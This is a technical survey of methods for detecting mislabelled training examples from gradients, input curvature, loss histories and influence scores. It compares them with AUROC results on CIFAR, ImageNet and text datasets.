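Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, observed this rise and fall in a small network trained on 30 points in a plane, with noise added to 30% of them. The boundary between the two classes stayed almost straight where the points did not conflict, and became complicated where the classes were mixed. The curvature of the loss around the points increased while the network was learning to classify them correctly, then decreased as the logits moved further apart, although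 the boundary hardly changed. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where the average curvature of the training images grew until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, and then shrank. On held-out images, whose labels the network never fitted, the curvature kept growing.

According to Bathula's *On the Geometry of Memorization*, fitting any labels that vary quickly from input to input, random or not, forces high curvature, meaning large second-order variation, in the network's internal representation. Random labels produced a few high spikes, while structured labels produced smooth variation spread over the whole space. This is encouraging for detectors, because they compare examples within one dataset, where a spike stands out. But a correct label can also differ from the labels of all nearby examples, and the network then needs the same kind of spike to fit it.

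### Loss-sensitivity

Arpit and colleagues proposed an early gradient score that differs from all the others, because it measures how one example's pixels affect the later loss on the whole dataset. They call it loss-sensitivity:

ḡ(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖∂Lₜ/∂x‖₁

Here Lₜ is the average loss after t training updates, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The example x affects Lₜ because it helped to set the weights. An update on x changes the weights from w to w − η∇_wℓ(w, x), where η is the learning rate. Changing a pixel of x slightly would therefore have changed the weights slightly, and with them the loss on every other example.

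Calculating this effect means treating the whole training run as one long formula and differentiating backwards through every update, which researchers call unrolling. The amount of computation grows with the number of updates, and the program must store or recompute all the intermediate weights. Arpit and colleagues did this for 1,000 digits from MNIST, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, and a network with two layers of 16 units. Unrolling the training of a modern image classifier would take far more computation.

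Only some examples had a high loss-sensitivity when the network trained on real digits, but nearly all did when it trained on random data. This fits the explanation of early learning, since the network depends on each random example but not on any single real digit. Arpit and colleagues also gave every example its own class, so the network had to tell even the real digits apart one by one. It still behaved differently on real and random data.

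These experiments compared whole datasets. They did not mix a few mislabelled examples into a correct dataset and check whether those examples got the highest scores, so they provide no AUROC or precision for detection. Loss-sensitivity may work as a detector, but the evidence shows only that it responds to memorisation.

### Variance of Gradients

Agarwal and colleagues built their score, Variance of Gradients (VoG), from saliency maps. A saliency map is a picture of an input gradient, in which bright pixels are those whose values affect a class's output most. VoG measures how much this map changes during training:

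VoG(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ √[ (1/K) Σₜ (Sₜᵢ − μᵢ)² ]

For the t-th saved copy of the model, Sₜᵢ is the derivative of the class logit with respect to pixel i, averaged over the colour channels. μᵢ is the mean of Sₜᵢ over all K copies, and N is the number of pixels. Agarwal and colleagues then standardise the scores within each class, because some classes have more variable gradients than others.

VoG requires one forward and one backward pass per example for each saved copy of the model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Agarwal and colleagues computed gradients every ten epochs over 350 epochs, but they found that the last three copies gave almost the same ranking as all of them. VoG therefore takes little compute, and a practitioner who has kept a few copies of a model can apply it after training.

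VoG lacks the factor 1 − p, so the label affects the unstandardised score only by determining which logit to use. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking remained useful when they replaced the given label with the model's own prediction. This helps people find difficult images in unlabelled data, but it also suggests that the score mainly reflects how difficult the image is, and much less whether the label fits it. The images with the highest scores often had cluttered backgrounds, unusual viewpoints or partly hidden objects, which supports this interpretation.

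To test VoG on wrong labels, Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the training labels and trained the network until it fitted all of them. The average score differed between the shuffled and unshuffled examples on both CIFAR datasets (p < 0.001). But with 50,000 examples, a significance test can detect a difference far too small to be useful for telling the two groups apart.

The meaning of a high VoG score also changes during training. When Agarwal and colleagues computed VoG over the first three epochs, high-scoring test images had a lower error rate than low-scoring ones. Over the last three epochs, they had a higher one. The researchers explain that the model's changes come mostly from easy examples at first and from difficult ones later. A practitioner who computed VoG early, when the loss is most informative about wrong labels, could therefore send the easiest images for review.

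People might also look for wrong labels by checking saliency maps for anything strange. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using a network that distinguished birds from dogs. They flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared the maps for a mislabelled image with the maps for the same image from a model trained with the correct label. Visual similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods of making the maps, where 1 means identical.

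The formula for the input gradient helps to explain this result. In a two-class linear model, flipping a label reverses the gradient's sign and changes its length, but the relative sizes of its entries stay the same. A heat map of absolute values, rescaled to the full range of brightness, would therefore look identical for either label. The gradient's norm can still be informative, but rescaling removes it from the map.

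Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that recognise dog breeds. The testers saw images, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, mostly because its predictions were wrong. The study shows that the maps had little influence on the testers' decisions when the predictions were also visible. It does not measure how well people can use such maps to find individual wrong labels, because the testers were judging a model.

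### Input loss curvature

The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input form a table called the Hessian, which has one entry for each pair of input values. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it has about 9.4 million entries. Garg and colleagues estimate its overall size without computing it. They calculate the input gradient for the image, raise or lower every pixel value by a tiny amount h, with the direction chosen at random, and calculate the gradient again. The more the loss curves around the image, the more the gradient changes:

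Curv(x) = (1/nT) Σₜ Σⱼ ‖∇ₓLₜ(x + hvⱼ) − ∇ₓLₜ(x)‖²

Each vⱼ is a random list of +1s and −1s, n is the number of lists, and T is the number of epochs. For small h, the average is proportional to the sum of the squares of the Hessian's entries, because products of different entries cancel out over the random signs. Garg and colleagues used n = 10 and h = 0.001, with pixel values between 0 and 1. With these settings, computing the score takes many times more compute than training alone. On ImageNet, they reduced the compute by calculating the score only every fourth epoch.

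Curvature scores averaged over training had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's estimates of memorisation on CIFAR-100, where 1 means that the two lists of scores are proportional. An older version, which used only the final model and a single direction chosen to increase the loss, reached 0.17. The two versions differ in both direction and timing, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from averaging over training.

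Garg and colleagues tested detection by changing between 1% and 10% of the labels to random wrong classes. The published version of the paper (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) adds learning time and second-split forgetting to the comparison. The table gives the AUROC at the lowest and highest noise rates.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 1% wrong | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong | CIFAR-100, 1% wrong | CIFAR-100, 10% wrong |
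|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label confidence | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.850 | 0.834 |
| Learning time | 0.873 | 0.830 | 0.852 | 0.785 |
| Confident learning | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Second-split forgetting | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.948 | 0.910 |
| Curvature | 0.974 | 0.929 | 0.909 | 0.843 |
| Curvature with second-split forgetting | 0.975 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.919 |

Curvature was clearly better than confident learning when 1% of the labels were wrong, but slightly worse on both datasets at 10%. Second-split forgetting was better than curvature on CIFAR-100 at every noise rate. Combining the two gave the best result in all four columns, so each must detect some errors the other misses. Garg and colleagues say they do not claim curvature is the best way to find mislabelled examples, and they recommend using it alongside other checks.

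These numbers differ greatly from those in the comparison that Ravikumar and colleagues published with Cumulative Sample Loss (CSL). On CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels wrong, they reported an AUROC of 0.989 for curvature, against 0.843 here, although both teams used an 18-layer network and random wrong labels. Learning time was close to random guessing in the CSL comparison but reached at least 0.785 here, so its poor result there was probably due to the set-up and not to the score itself. Differences in training settings, such as the number of epochs, may explain some of this. The same score can vary more between two studies than the best scores vary within one, which matters when choosing a detector.

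Curvature also revealed an unexpected error, duplicate images with conflicting labels. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates of this kind. On ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 were. One picture, for example, was labelled both "girl" and "baby", and another both "folding chair" and "rocking chair". Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimates had not revealed these pairs, possibly because they compare models trained with and without an image, and when one copy is left out, the other may remain in the training data.

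Conflicting duplicates stand out because the network cannot easily fit both labels. If two copies have identical pixels, the network gives them the same probabilities, so at least one of the two labels has a probability p of 0.5 or less. For most other images, 1 − p shrinks towards zero during training, and so does the curvature. With weight decay, only a few of the pairs reached the top of the ranking. Garg and colleagues suggest that weight decay makes the network less likely to memorise the pairs, and recommend training both with and without it.

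The loss also stays high when p cannot rise above 0.5, and conflicting duplicates were among CSL's highest-scoring images. The discovery therefore shows that such scores are useful for auditing a dataset, but not that finding the duplicates required second derivatives. Duplicates with matching labels cause no conflict, and Garg and colleagues' method misses many of them.

### Why curvature should be related to memorisation

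Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, proved an upper limit on Feldman's memorisation value:

|mem(i)| ≤ (1/L) × E[curvature at example i, for models trained without it] + c₁

L is the largest possible loss, E is an average over the randomness of training, and c₁ is the same for all examples. The proof approximates the loss around one example by a quadratic function and uses that function to estimate the loss at a nearby example. This requires the second derivatives to change smoothly and the dataset to contain a similar enough example. The theorem also assumes that removing one example changes the average loss very little.

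The constant c₁ limits how useful the theorem is for real networks. One part of it is (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ is an upper bound on the difference between the training loss and the loss on new data. With 50,000 examples, this part alone is larger than 1 unless γ is below about five millionths of L. Memorisation can never exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't restrict it at all for a network that overfits noticeably. The evidence linking curvature to memorisation is mainly experimental. Ravikumar and colleagues found the two to be roughly proportional on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

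The theorem also refers to curvature in models that did not train on the example, while Garg and colleagues' score uses a model that did. The distinction seems to matter in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise and sometimes reproduce images from their training data. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained such models on between 128 and 10,240 images. They then generated 10,000 images and counted as copies those that were much closer to one training image than to any other.

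On a set of small face photographs, the average curvature of the training images rose as the model copied them more. The average for held-out images began to diverge from it when copying accelerated, which suggests a rule for when to stop training. When copying began, the training images that the model reproduced had higher curvature than the others. But once copying was heavy and every training image appeared among the generated ones, an individual image's curvature did not predict how often the model had copied it.

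To describe individual images, Sule and colleagues instead used the change in the log probability of generating an image when that image is included in the training data. They proved a limit on this change that depends partly on the curvature in a model trained without the image and on the image's distance to its nearest neighbour. These diffusion models have no class labels, so the results don't directly apply to mislabelled examples. But they suggest that a score that tracks memorisation on average may not rank individual examples correctly.

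### Cumulative Sample Gradient

The most direct test of the input gradient comes from Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. Their score, Cumulative Sample Gradient (CSG), adds up the squared norm of the input gradient over training:

CSG(i) = Σₜ ‖∇ₓℓ(wₜ, i)‖²

This measure replaces the loss in CSL with the input gradient. It takes much less computation than curvature, because ordinary training already does nearly all the necessary calculations. The backward pass computes δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the first layer's outputs, separately for each example. Multiplying δ by the first layer's weights W gives the input gradient. Getting parameter gradients for each example takes extra computation, because training normally sums them over a batch.

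The same calculation shows how closely the two gradients are related. The parameter gradient of the first layer has norm ‖δ‖‖x‖, and the norm of the input gradient is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖, so

‖∇ₓℓ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖∇_Wℓ‖ / ‖x‖

*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Papernotes' summary of the full paper, states this result in terms of the norm of all the weights. The result holds if the input affects the network only through the first layer. As long as the weights stay bounded, the input gradient must therefore shrink when the parameter gradient does. Training pushes the parameter gradients towards zero, so it also reduces the input gradients, even though it never changes the inputs.

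Ravikumar and colleagues use the input gradient to define when the network has learned an example. The learning time Tᵢ is the smallest number of steps T for which

(1/T) Σₜ ‖∇ₓℓ(wₜ, i)‖² ≤ τ

where the sum runs over the first T steps and τ is a chosen threshold. As with CSL, averaging smooths out fluctuations between epochs. The threshold has to be lower than the gradient at the start of training, or every example would count as learned after one step.

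They then prove two limits on CSG, both for averages. The first is

average CSG ≤ C₁ × average learning time + C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Much of this follows from the definition. At the learning time, the average squared gradient is at most τ, so the sum up to that point is at most τTᵢ. Only what accumulates afterwards requires a separate argument.

The second limit is that average CSG is at most proportional to average memorisation, so a group with a high CSG must contain some memorisation. This is the reverse of the result for CSL, and it is more useful for a detector because it concerns the highest-ranked examples. But the proof assumes that removing one example barely changes the trained model and that the loss is bounded, which cross-entropy is not.

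CSG also includes a rule for when to stop training, which is when the norm of the network's weights peaks. The average input gradient rises during training, peaks and then declines. Ravikumar and colleagues found that the weight norm peaks at the same time, which is also when the loss on held-out data reaches its first minimum, so a practitioner doesn't need a validation set to decide when to stop. According to Papernotes, reaching this point takes only 10% to 30% of the usual number of epochs.

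At that point, an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 74.9% at the end of full training. The lower accuracy matters little if the network is only used to score the data, but someone who also wants an accurate classifier has to continue training or start again with the cleaned dataset. The rule stops training well before accuracy peaks, which is an advantage for large networks that reach their best accuracy only after fitting the wrong labels.

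Stopping early accounts for much of the claimed gain in speed. The paper describes CSG as about 140 times faster than curvature and 10 times faster than CSL. Calculating CSL during training adds almost no computation, so the gain over CSL must come from running fewer epochs. Ravikumar and colleagues also apply early stopping to the loss with a second score, Sample Gradient Assisted Loss (SGAL), which sums the losses up to the stopping point. The table gives each score's correlation with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimates, as reported by Papernotes.

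| Score | Computation relative to CSL | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | 1 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SGAL | 0.1–0.3 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| CSG | 0.1–0.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Curvature | 14 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Both loss-based scores track memorisation better than CSG does, and curvature tracks it worst. A score that tracks memorisation better is not necessarily better at finding wrong labels, because networks also memorise unusual images with correct labels, which a detector should rank below mislabelled ones. The order of the scores changes when they are used to detect wrong labels on CIFAR-100, as the AUROC values in the next table show.

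| Score | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.9876 | 0.9892 | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |
| CSL | 0.9891 | 0.9895 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 |
| CSG | 0.9896 | 0.9904 | 0.9934 | 0.9936 |

CSG comes first at every noise rate, but the margins are very small. With 5% of the labels wrong, an average of about 494 correctly labelled images rank above each mislabelled one under CSG, and about 518 under CSL. A different random seed might reverse that difference. At 30%, the averages are about 224 and 340. Curvature also overtakes CSL at the two higher noise rates, so derivatives with respect to the input may help more when many labels are wrong.

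At 30% noise, SGAL did far worse than CSG, with an AUROC of 0.847 against 0.994. If CSG also stopped early in this test, the gradient can separate wrong labels from correct ones long before the summed loss can, which would be a substantial advantage. If CSG ran for the whole of training, the result mainly shows that stopping early makes a loss-based score much less accurate. CSL ran to the end of training and reached 0.990 at the same noise rate, so someone who trains the model fully anyway gains little from using the gradient instead of the loss.

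## What happens once the model has fitted the wrong labels?

Scores such as CSL and CSG add up values from many epochs, so they still reflect the earlier epochs, when the model's predictions differed from the wrong labels. Someone who has only the finished model cannot compute them. By the end of training, the model usually predicts the wrong labels, and its loss and gradients on mislabelled examples look much like those on correctly labelled ones.

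### Why the signal fades

As the model fits a label, its probability p for that label approaches 1. The loss and the factor 1 − p in both gradients then shrink together, each reaching about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

The AUROC falls because the losses of mislabelled examples drop to nearly the same level as the rest. These examples start with the largest gaps between prediction and label, so their losses have the furthest to fall. By the end, the model may give a wrong label a probability of 0.998 and the correct label of a hard example 0.996, so the correctly labelled example has the higher loss and looks more suspicious. Small losses alone would not lower the AUROC, since dividing every loss by a thousand would leave the examples in the same order.

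Li and colleagues write the parameter gradient as

∇_θ ℓ = −(1 − p) ∇_θ φ

where θ stands for the weights and φ is the label's logit minus a weighted average of the other logits. Two common scores measure the size of this gradient. The gradient norm, as they compute it, adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the self-influence adds up their squares. Both contain 1 − p, so both shrink as the model fits the label.

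### How much of the signal is left

Li and colleagues measured the fading in two image classifiers, ViT-S (a small vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-T (a small convolutional network). Both had already learned general visual features from ImageNet. The researchers trained them further on datasets with wrong labels, usually for 40 epochs, well past the point where accuracy on new images peaks. They saved copies of each model during training, starting after epoch 2, and used each copy to score the training examples. They repeated every run five times.

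Many of the wrong labels were real mistakes. The researchers used three sets of human labels from CIFAR-10N, with 9.0%, 17.2% and 40.2% of labels wrong. They also used CIFAR-100N, the web labels of Food-101N, and CIFAR-10H with one randomly chosen annotator per image, and added symmetric noise to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the food dataset Food-101. Using two models with each set of labels gave 22 combinations. The table gives the AUROC for six of them, all with ViT-S.

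| Labels | Loss, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 40 | Gradient norm, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | 0.990 | 0.880 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | 0.993 | 0.842 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 0.932 | 0.799 | 0.799 |

On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the final model predicted about 99% of the wrong labels. For a random pair of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled example, the correctly labelled one had the higher loss about one time in four, compared with one time in fifty after epoch 2. Self-influence was always within 0.003 of the gradient norm.

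These are all parameter gradients, taken from the last four blocks of the network. Li and colleagues did not test input gradients, which contain the same factor and so probably fade too. However, the steep slopes around a fitted wrong label could keep some input gradients relatively large. The experiments with parameter gradients don't show which effect is stronger.

### Comparing the pattern of the gradient instead of its size

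Fitting a wrong label mainly reduces the size of the example's gradient. Methods that estimate how much each training example influences a model underrate examples with a low loss, because these usually have small gradients. To correct this, *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) proposed dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.

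Li and colleagues build their detector on a similar idea from their earlier work, called the gradient allocation. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) used it to study why accuracy becomes higher on training data than on held-out data. Its explanation was that training relies more and more on narrow features that few examples share. A mislabelled example lacks the features that the rest of its labelled class shares, so the model has to fit it through narrow features.

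The detector, called the label-swap audit, works as follows:

1. Compute the parameter gradient of an example's loss with its given label. For ViT-S, this covers about 2.95 million weights.
2. Take the absolute value of each entry and divide it by the sum of all of them. The result is the allocation, which shows where the example would change the network, but not how strongly.
3. Average the allocations of all examples that have the same label, leaving out the example under test.
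4. Compare the example's allocation with every class average, and find the most similar class other than its own.
5. Give the example that class as its label, and compute its allocation again.
6. Flag the example if it fits the new label better than the given one.

Fit means a margin between similarities:

m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − max_{c≠y} cos(q(y), μ_c)

Here q(y) is the allocation of the example with label y, μ_c is the average allocation of class c, and cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog". With this label, its similarity might be 0.70 to the dog average and 0.68 to the cat average, a margin of 0.02. With the label "cat", it might be 0.80 to the cat average and 0.66 to the next closest class, a margin of 0.14. Because the second margin is larger, the audit flags the picture and proposes "cat". The rule compares two margins for the same example, so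 it doesn't require a threshold.

The second step removes the factor 1 − p. If a gradient of (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) shrinks to (0.006, −0.003, 0.001), the allocation is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in both cases. The allocation can still change as the weights change during training, but the model's confidence no longer affects it directly.

The pattern identifies the class because a layer's gradient combines the layer's input with the error that comes back from the output. The input depends on the picture, while the error depends largely on the label. The gradient for a cat labelled "dog" therefore combines a cat's input with a dog's error, and matches neither class well. Changing the label to "cat" makes the input and the error agree.

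On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the audit had an AUROC of 0.965 with the final ViT-S model. Without the division in step 2, the AUROC dropped to 0.784. Cosine similarity already ignores the length of an example's own gradient, so the division must matter through the class averages, which the few examples with large gradients would otherwise dominate. Rescaling the gradients is not enough on its own, since keeping the signs of the entries gave an AUROC of only 0.765 even with the division.

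### The last layer loses the signal anyway

The audit's performance also depends on which layers it uses. Across the 11 noisy datasets with ViT-S, its average AUROC on the final model was 0.958 with the last four blocks, but 0.654 with only the classifier head, the layer that produces the logits. After epoch 2, the classifier head alone had given 0.957. Li and colleagues suggest that fitting wrong labels changes the final features more than the activations in earlier blocks.

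In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) also found a temporary signal in the last layer. They measured the effective rank of the last-layer gradients, roughly the number of different directions the examples' gradients spread across. The effective rank grew while networks memorised wrong labels, then shrank. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the effective rank peaked at 29 with correct labels and at 97 with 60% of the labels wrong.

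They then scored each example by how much the effective rank fell when they removed its gradient. At the peak, 94% of the 100 highest-scoring examples from the noisiest CIFAR-10N set were mislabelled, compared with 40% of all scored examples. In a separate test with 50% symmetric noise, the correctly labelled images with the highest losses scored close to zero, while mislabelled images that the network had already memorised scored highly. The score was much less useful further down the list, and its AUROC on the human labels was only 0.608. Bathula and Joshi do not recommend it as a general detector.

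The theory helps explain why rescaling cannot always recover the signal. Effective rank does not change if every gradient shrinks by the same proportion, yet individual examples contribute less to it late in training. The last-layer gradients must therefore lose information in their pattern as well as in their size.

### Detection and noise-rate results

In all 22 combinations, the label-swap audit had the highest AUROC of the scores that use only the final model. It averaged 0.949, compared with 0.838 for the loss and 0.830 for the gradient norm. The next best score averaged 0.888 and was based on a similar comparison using the features that enter the classifier head.

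The audit flags far fewer errors than one might expect from its AUROC. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels and on CIFAR-100N, it found between 31% and 72% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset and model, and between 94% and 98% of its flags were correct. Checking whether the model's prediction differs from the label found at most 1% of the errors, because the model now predicts nearly all of the wrong labels. Most of the errors the audit missed were confusions between similar classes.

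Confident learning was about as accurate as the audit. Across the 11 datasets with ViT-S, its average AUROC was 0.969 and the audit's was 0.958, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its flags were less precise (85% against 94%), but it found more of the errors. It also needed four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes on the CIFAR datasets, while the audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 examples.

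The share of examples that the audit flags also serves as an estimate of the noise rate. It relates to the true rate by

estimated rate = true rate × recall / precision

In a sample of the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, 39.4% were wrong. The final model detected wrong labels with a recall of 0.716 and a precision of 0.973, which gives an estimate of 29% wrong, down from 38.8% after epoch 2. Counting disagreements between predictions and labels gave an equally good estimate after epoch 2 (39.5%), but only 0.6% at the end of training.

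Li and colleagues describe the estimate from a fitted model as a lower bound, because the audit misses many errors but raises few false alarms. On datasets with clean labels, the final models flagged at most 1% of examples. The lower bound can help someone decide whether to accept a batch of labels. If the audit flags 20% of the batch and nearly all the flags are correct, at least about 20% of the labels are wrong.

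However, the bound is a pattern in the experiments, not a mathematical guarantee. The estimate is too high whenever recall exceeds precision. This happened on a dataset of 1,000 species with 40% symmetric noise, where the audit found 97% of the errors with 92% precision and therefore estimated a noise rate of 42.5%. A model that has not yet learned its correct labels can produce much larger overestimates. After epoch 2 on Food-101N, the estimate for ViT-S was 36%, but the true rate was 19%. The model's accuracy on its training labels helps to identify this problem, since it was only about 65% at that point.

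### Weaker results on text

For text, Li and colleagues trained the language models RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B. In one dataset of news articles, 37.8% of the human labels were wrong, and three other datasets had 40% symmetric noise. The audit again had the highest AUROC of the final-model scores in all nine combinations, but it averaged only 0.723, while the others averaged between 0.53 and 0.58.

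The results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. For DeBERTa on movie-review sentiment, the AUROC ranged from 0.628 to 0.782. The noise-rate estimates were often too low to be useful. For RoBERTa on the news articles, the audit flagged at most 1% of examples when 37.4% were mislabelled. Someone who relied on this lower bound would learn very little about the dataset and might wrongly conclude that the labels were clean.

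### Adding up self-influence over saved copies

The alternative is to keep some record of training from before the model fitted the wrong labels. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn, which estimates how much training on one example z lowered the loss on another example z′. To a first approximation, an update on z with learning rate η lowers the loss on z′ by η∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′). TracIn adds up these amounts over saved copies of the model:

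TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

If z and z′ are the same example, each term is the learning rate times the squared norm of that example's parameter gradient. The sum is the example's self-influence over training. Mislabelled examples should score highly, because training on other examples does little to help the model fit the wrong labels. CSG has the same form but uses the input gradient and leaves out the learning rate.

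The derivation assumes that each update uses a single example, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. The sum can still be a useful score. Pruthi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to the incorrect class to which a model trained on the correct labels gave the highest probability. They then trained a network on the changed labels until it fitted 99.6% of the training set. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first 20% of the TracIn ranking, compared with less than 50% for two earlier influence methods. A person checking those 10,000 images would find just over 4,000 errors, so more than half of the flagged images would be false alarms.

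The choice of copies affects the result. In the same experiment, the copy from epoch 30 ranked many mislabelled deer and frogs highly, while the one from epoch 150 tended to rank trucks highly, probably because the network learns classes at different times. Pruthi and colleagues also found that copies saved while the loss was falling quickly were more informative than evenly spaced ones. Late copies add little because their gradients are small.

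Li and colleagues compared the label-swap audit with TracIn computed over their five saved copies. The table gives the AUROC for the same ViT-S models as before.

| Labels | Audit, epoch 2 | Audit, epoch 40 | TracIn, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | 0.991 | 0.958 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
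| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 0.944 | 0.912 | 0.920 |

Over all 22 combinations, TracIn averaged 0.935 and the audit averaged 0.949, a difference that was not significant. On text, TracIn had the higher average, 0.760 against 0.723, but this difference was not significant either. The plain loss after epoch 2 beat TracIn in all six rows, with values between 0.932 and 0.999, so a practitioner with a suitable copy of the model from early in training may not need gradients.

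### Counting wrong predictions

Another way to preserve the early signal is to count mistakes during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, call each epoch in which the model's prediction differs from the given label a wrong event:

wrong events(i) = Σₜ 1[fₜ(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here fₜ(xᵢ) is the class the model predicts for example i after epoch t. If the model gets an example wrong for 60 epochs and then memorises its label, the count of wrong predictions stays at 60 however long training continues. The loss measured at a single epoch after memorisation would be nearly zero.

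Zhang and colleagues compared the count with the current loss in an 18-layer network that they trained from scratch. The table gives the AUROC.

| Dataset and noise | Loss, epoch 20 | Loss, epoch 100 | Wrong events, epoch 20 | Wrong events, epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% instance-dependent | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
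| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

By epoch 100, the loss was not much better than guessing at detecting wrong labels, while the count worked almost as well as before. The difference also appears with a fixed threshold. In a pretrained network on CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise, a threshold of 0.5 on the loss found 85% of the wrong labels after epoch 5 but only 2% after epoch 30. With the same threshold, the count still found 96% after epoch 30, and its precision had risen from 73% to 89%.

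These comparisons favour the count, because it uses every epoch so far while the loss uses only one. The accumulated loss, which is essentially CSL, is a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested it indirectly, by using each score to guide a classifier's training on noisy labels and measuring the resulting accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise, the accuracy was 72.6% with the single loss, 79.1% with the accumulated loss and 83.4% with the count. Accumulating the loss therefore accounted for more than half of the count's gain over the single loss.

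The rest may come from limiting how much any one epoch can affect the score. A loss can be very large if the model briefly forgets an example, but a wrong event adds only one to the count. Because each epoch adds either zero or one, the count can take only six values after five epochs, so many examples tie early in training. Zhang and colleagues warn that the count works less well when more than 90% of the labels are wrong.

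### What to do with and without early copies

Anyone about to train a model can avoid most of these problems by recording each example's loss or wrong events from the first epoch, which takes almost no extra computation. If training is already over but early copies of the model exist, the loss from one of them is a good place to start, though using several is safer. For the pretrained image models, epoch 2 worked well on the CIFAR datasets. On Food-101, however, the models still predicted fewer than half of their training labels at that point, so many high losses would come from correct labels they had not learned yet.

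If only the final model exists, the label-swap audit is the best option so far for images, but a short new training run may work just as well. Training ViT-S for 40 epochs took about half an hour in Li and colleagues' experiments, so two epochs would take about a minute and a half, while auditing all 50,000 CIFAR images took almost two and a half minutes. The loss from the short run would have a slightly higher AUROC on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, 0.980 against 0.965. A run this short requires a pretrained network and settings that suit the data, and a network trained from scratch would need longer.

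The audit is more useful when retraining is impossible, or when the person checking the labels isn't allowed to see the data. The data owner can compute 2K + 4 numbers per example, where K is the number of classes, and send only those. For CIFAR-10, that is 24 numbers per image. Li and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from these numbers. It picked out the right image from 1,000 candidates for 0.67% of the examples, compared with 3.0% when it received the model's final features. The checker still has to trust the owner to compute the numbers correctly.

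## How are the scores used to clean a dataset?

A score ranks the training examples, but someone cleaning a dataset still has to decide how many to flag and what to do with them. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a scoring model on the whole dataset.
2. Score every example, for instance by its summed loss or its AUM.
3. Choose a threshold and flag the examples beyond it.
4. Delete, relabel, down-weight or review the flagged examples.
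5. Train a new model on the cleaned dataset.

The new model starts from fresh weights because the scoring model may already have memorised some of the wrong labels. AUM rankings hardly change between architectures, so the scoring model can probably be a much smaller network than the new one.

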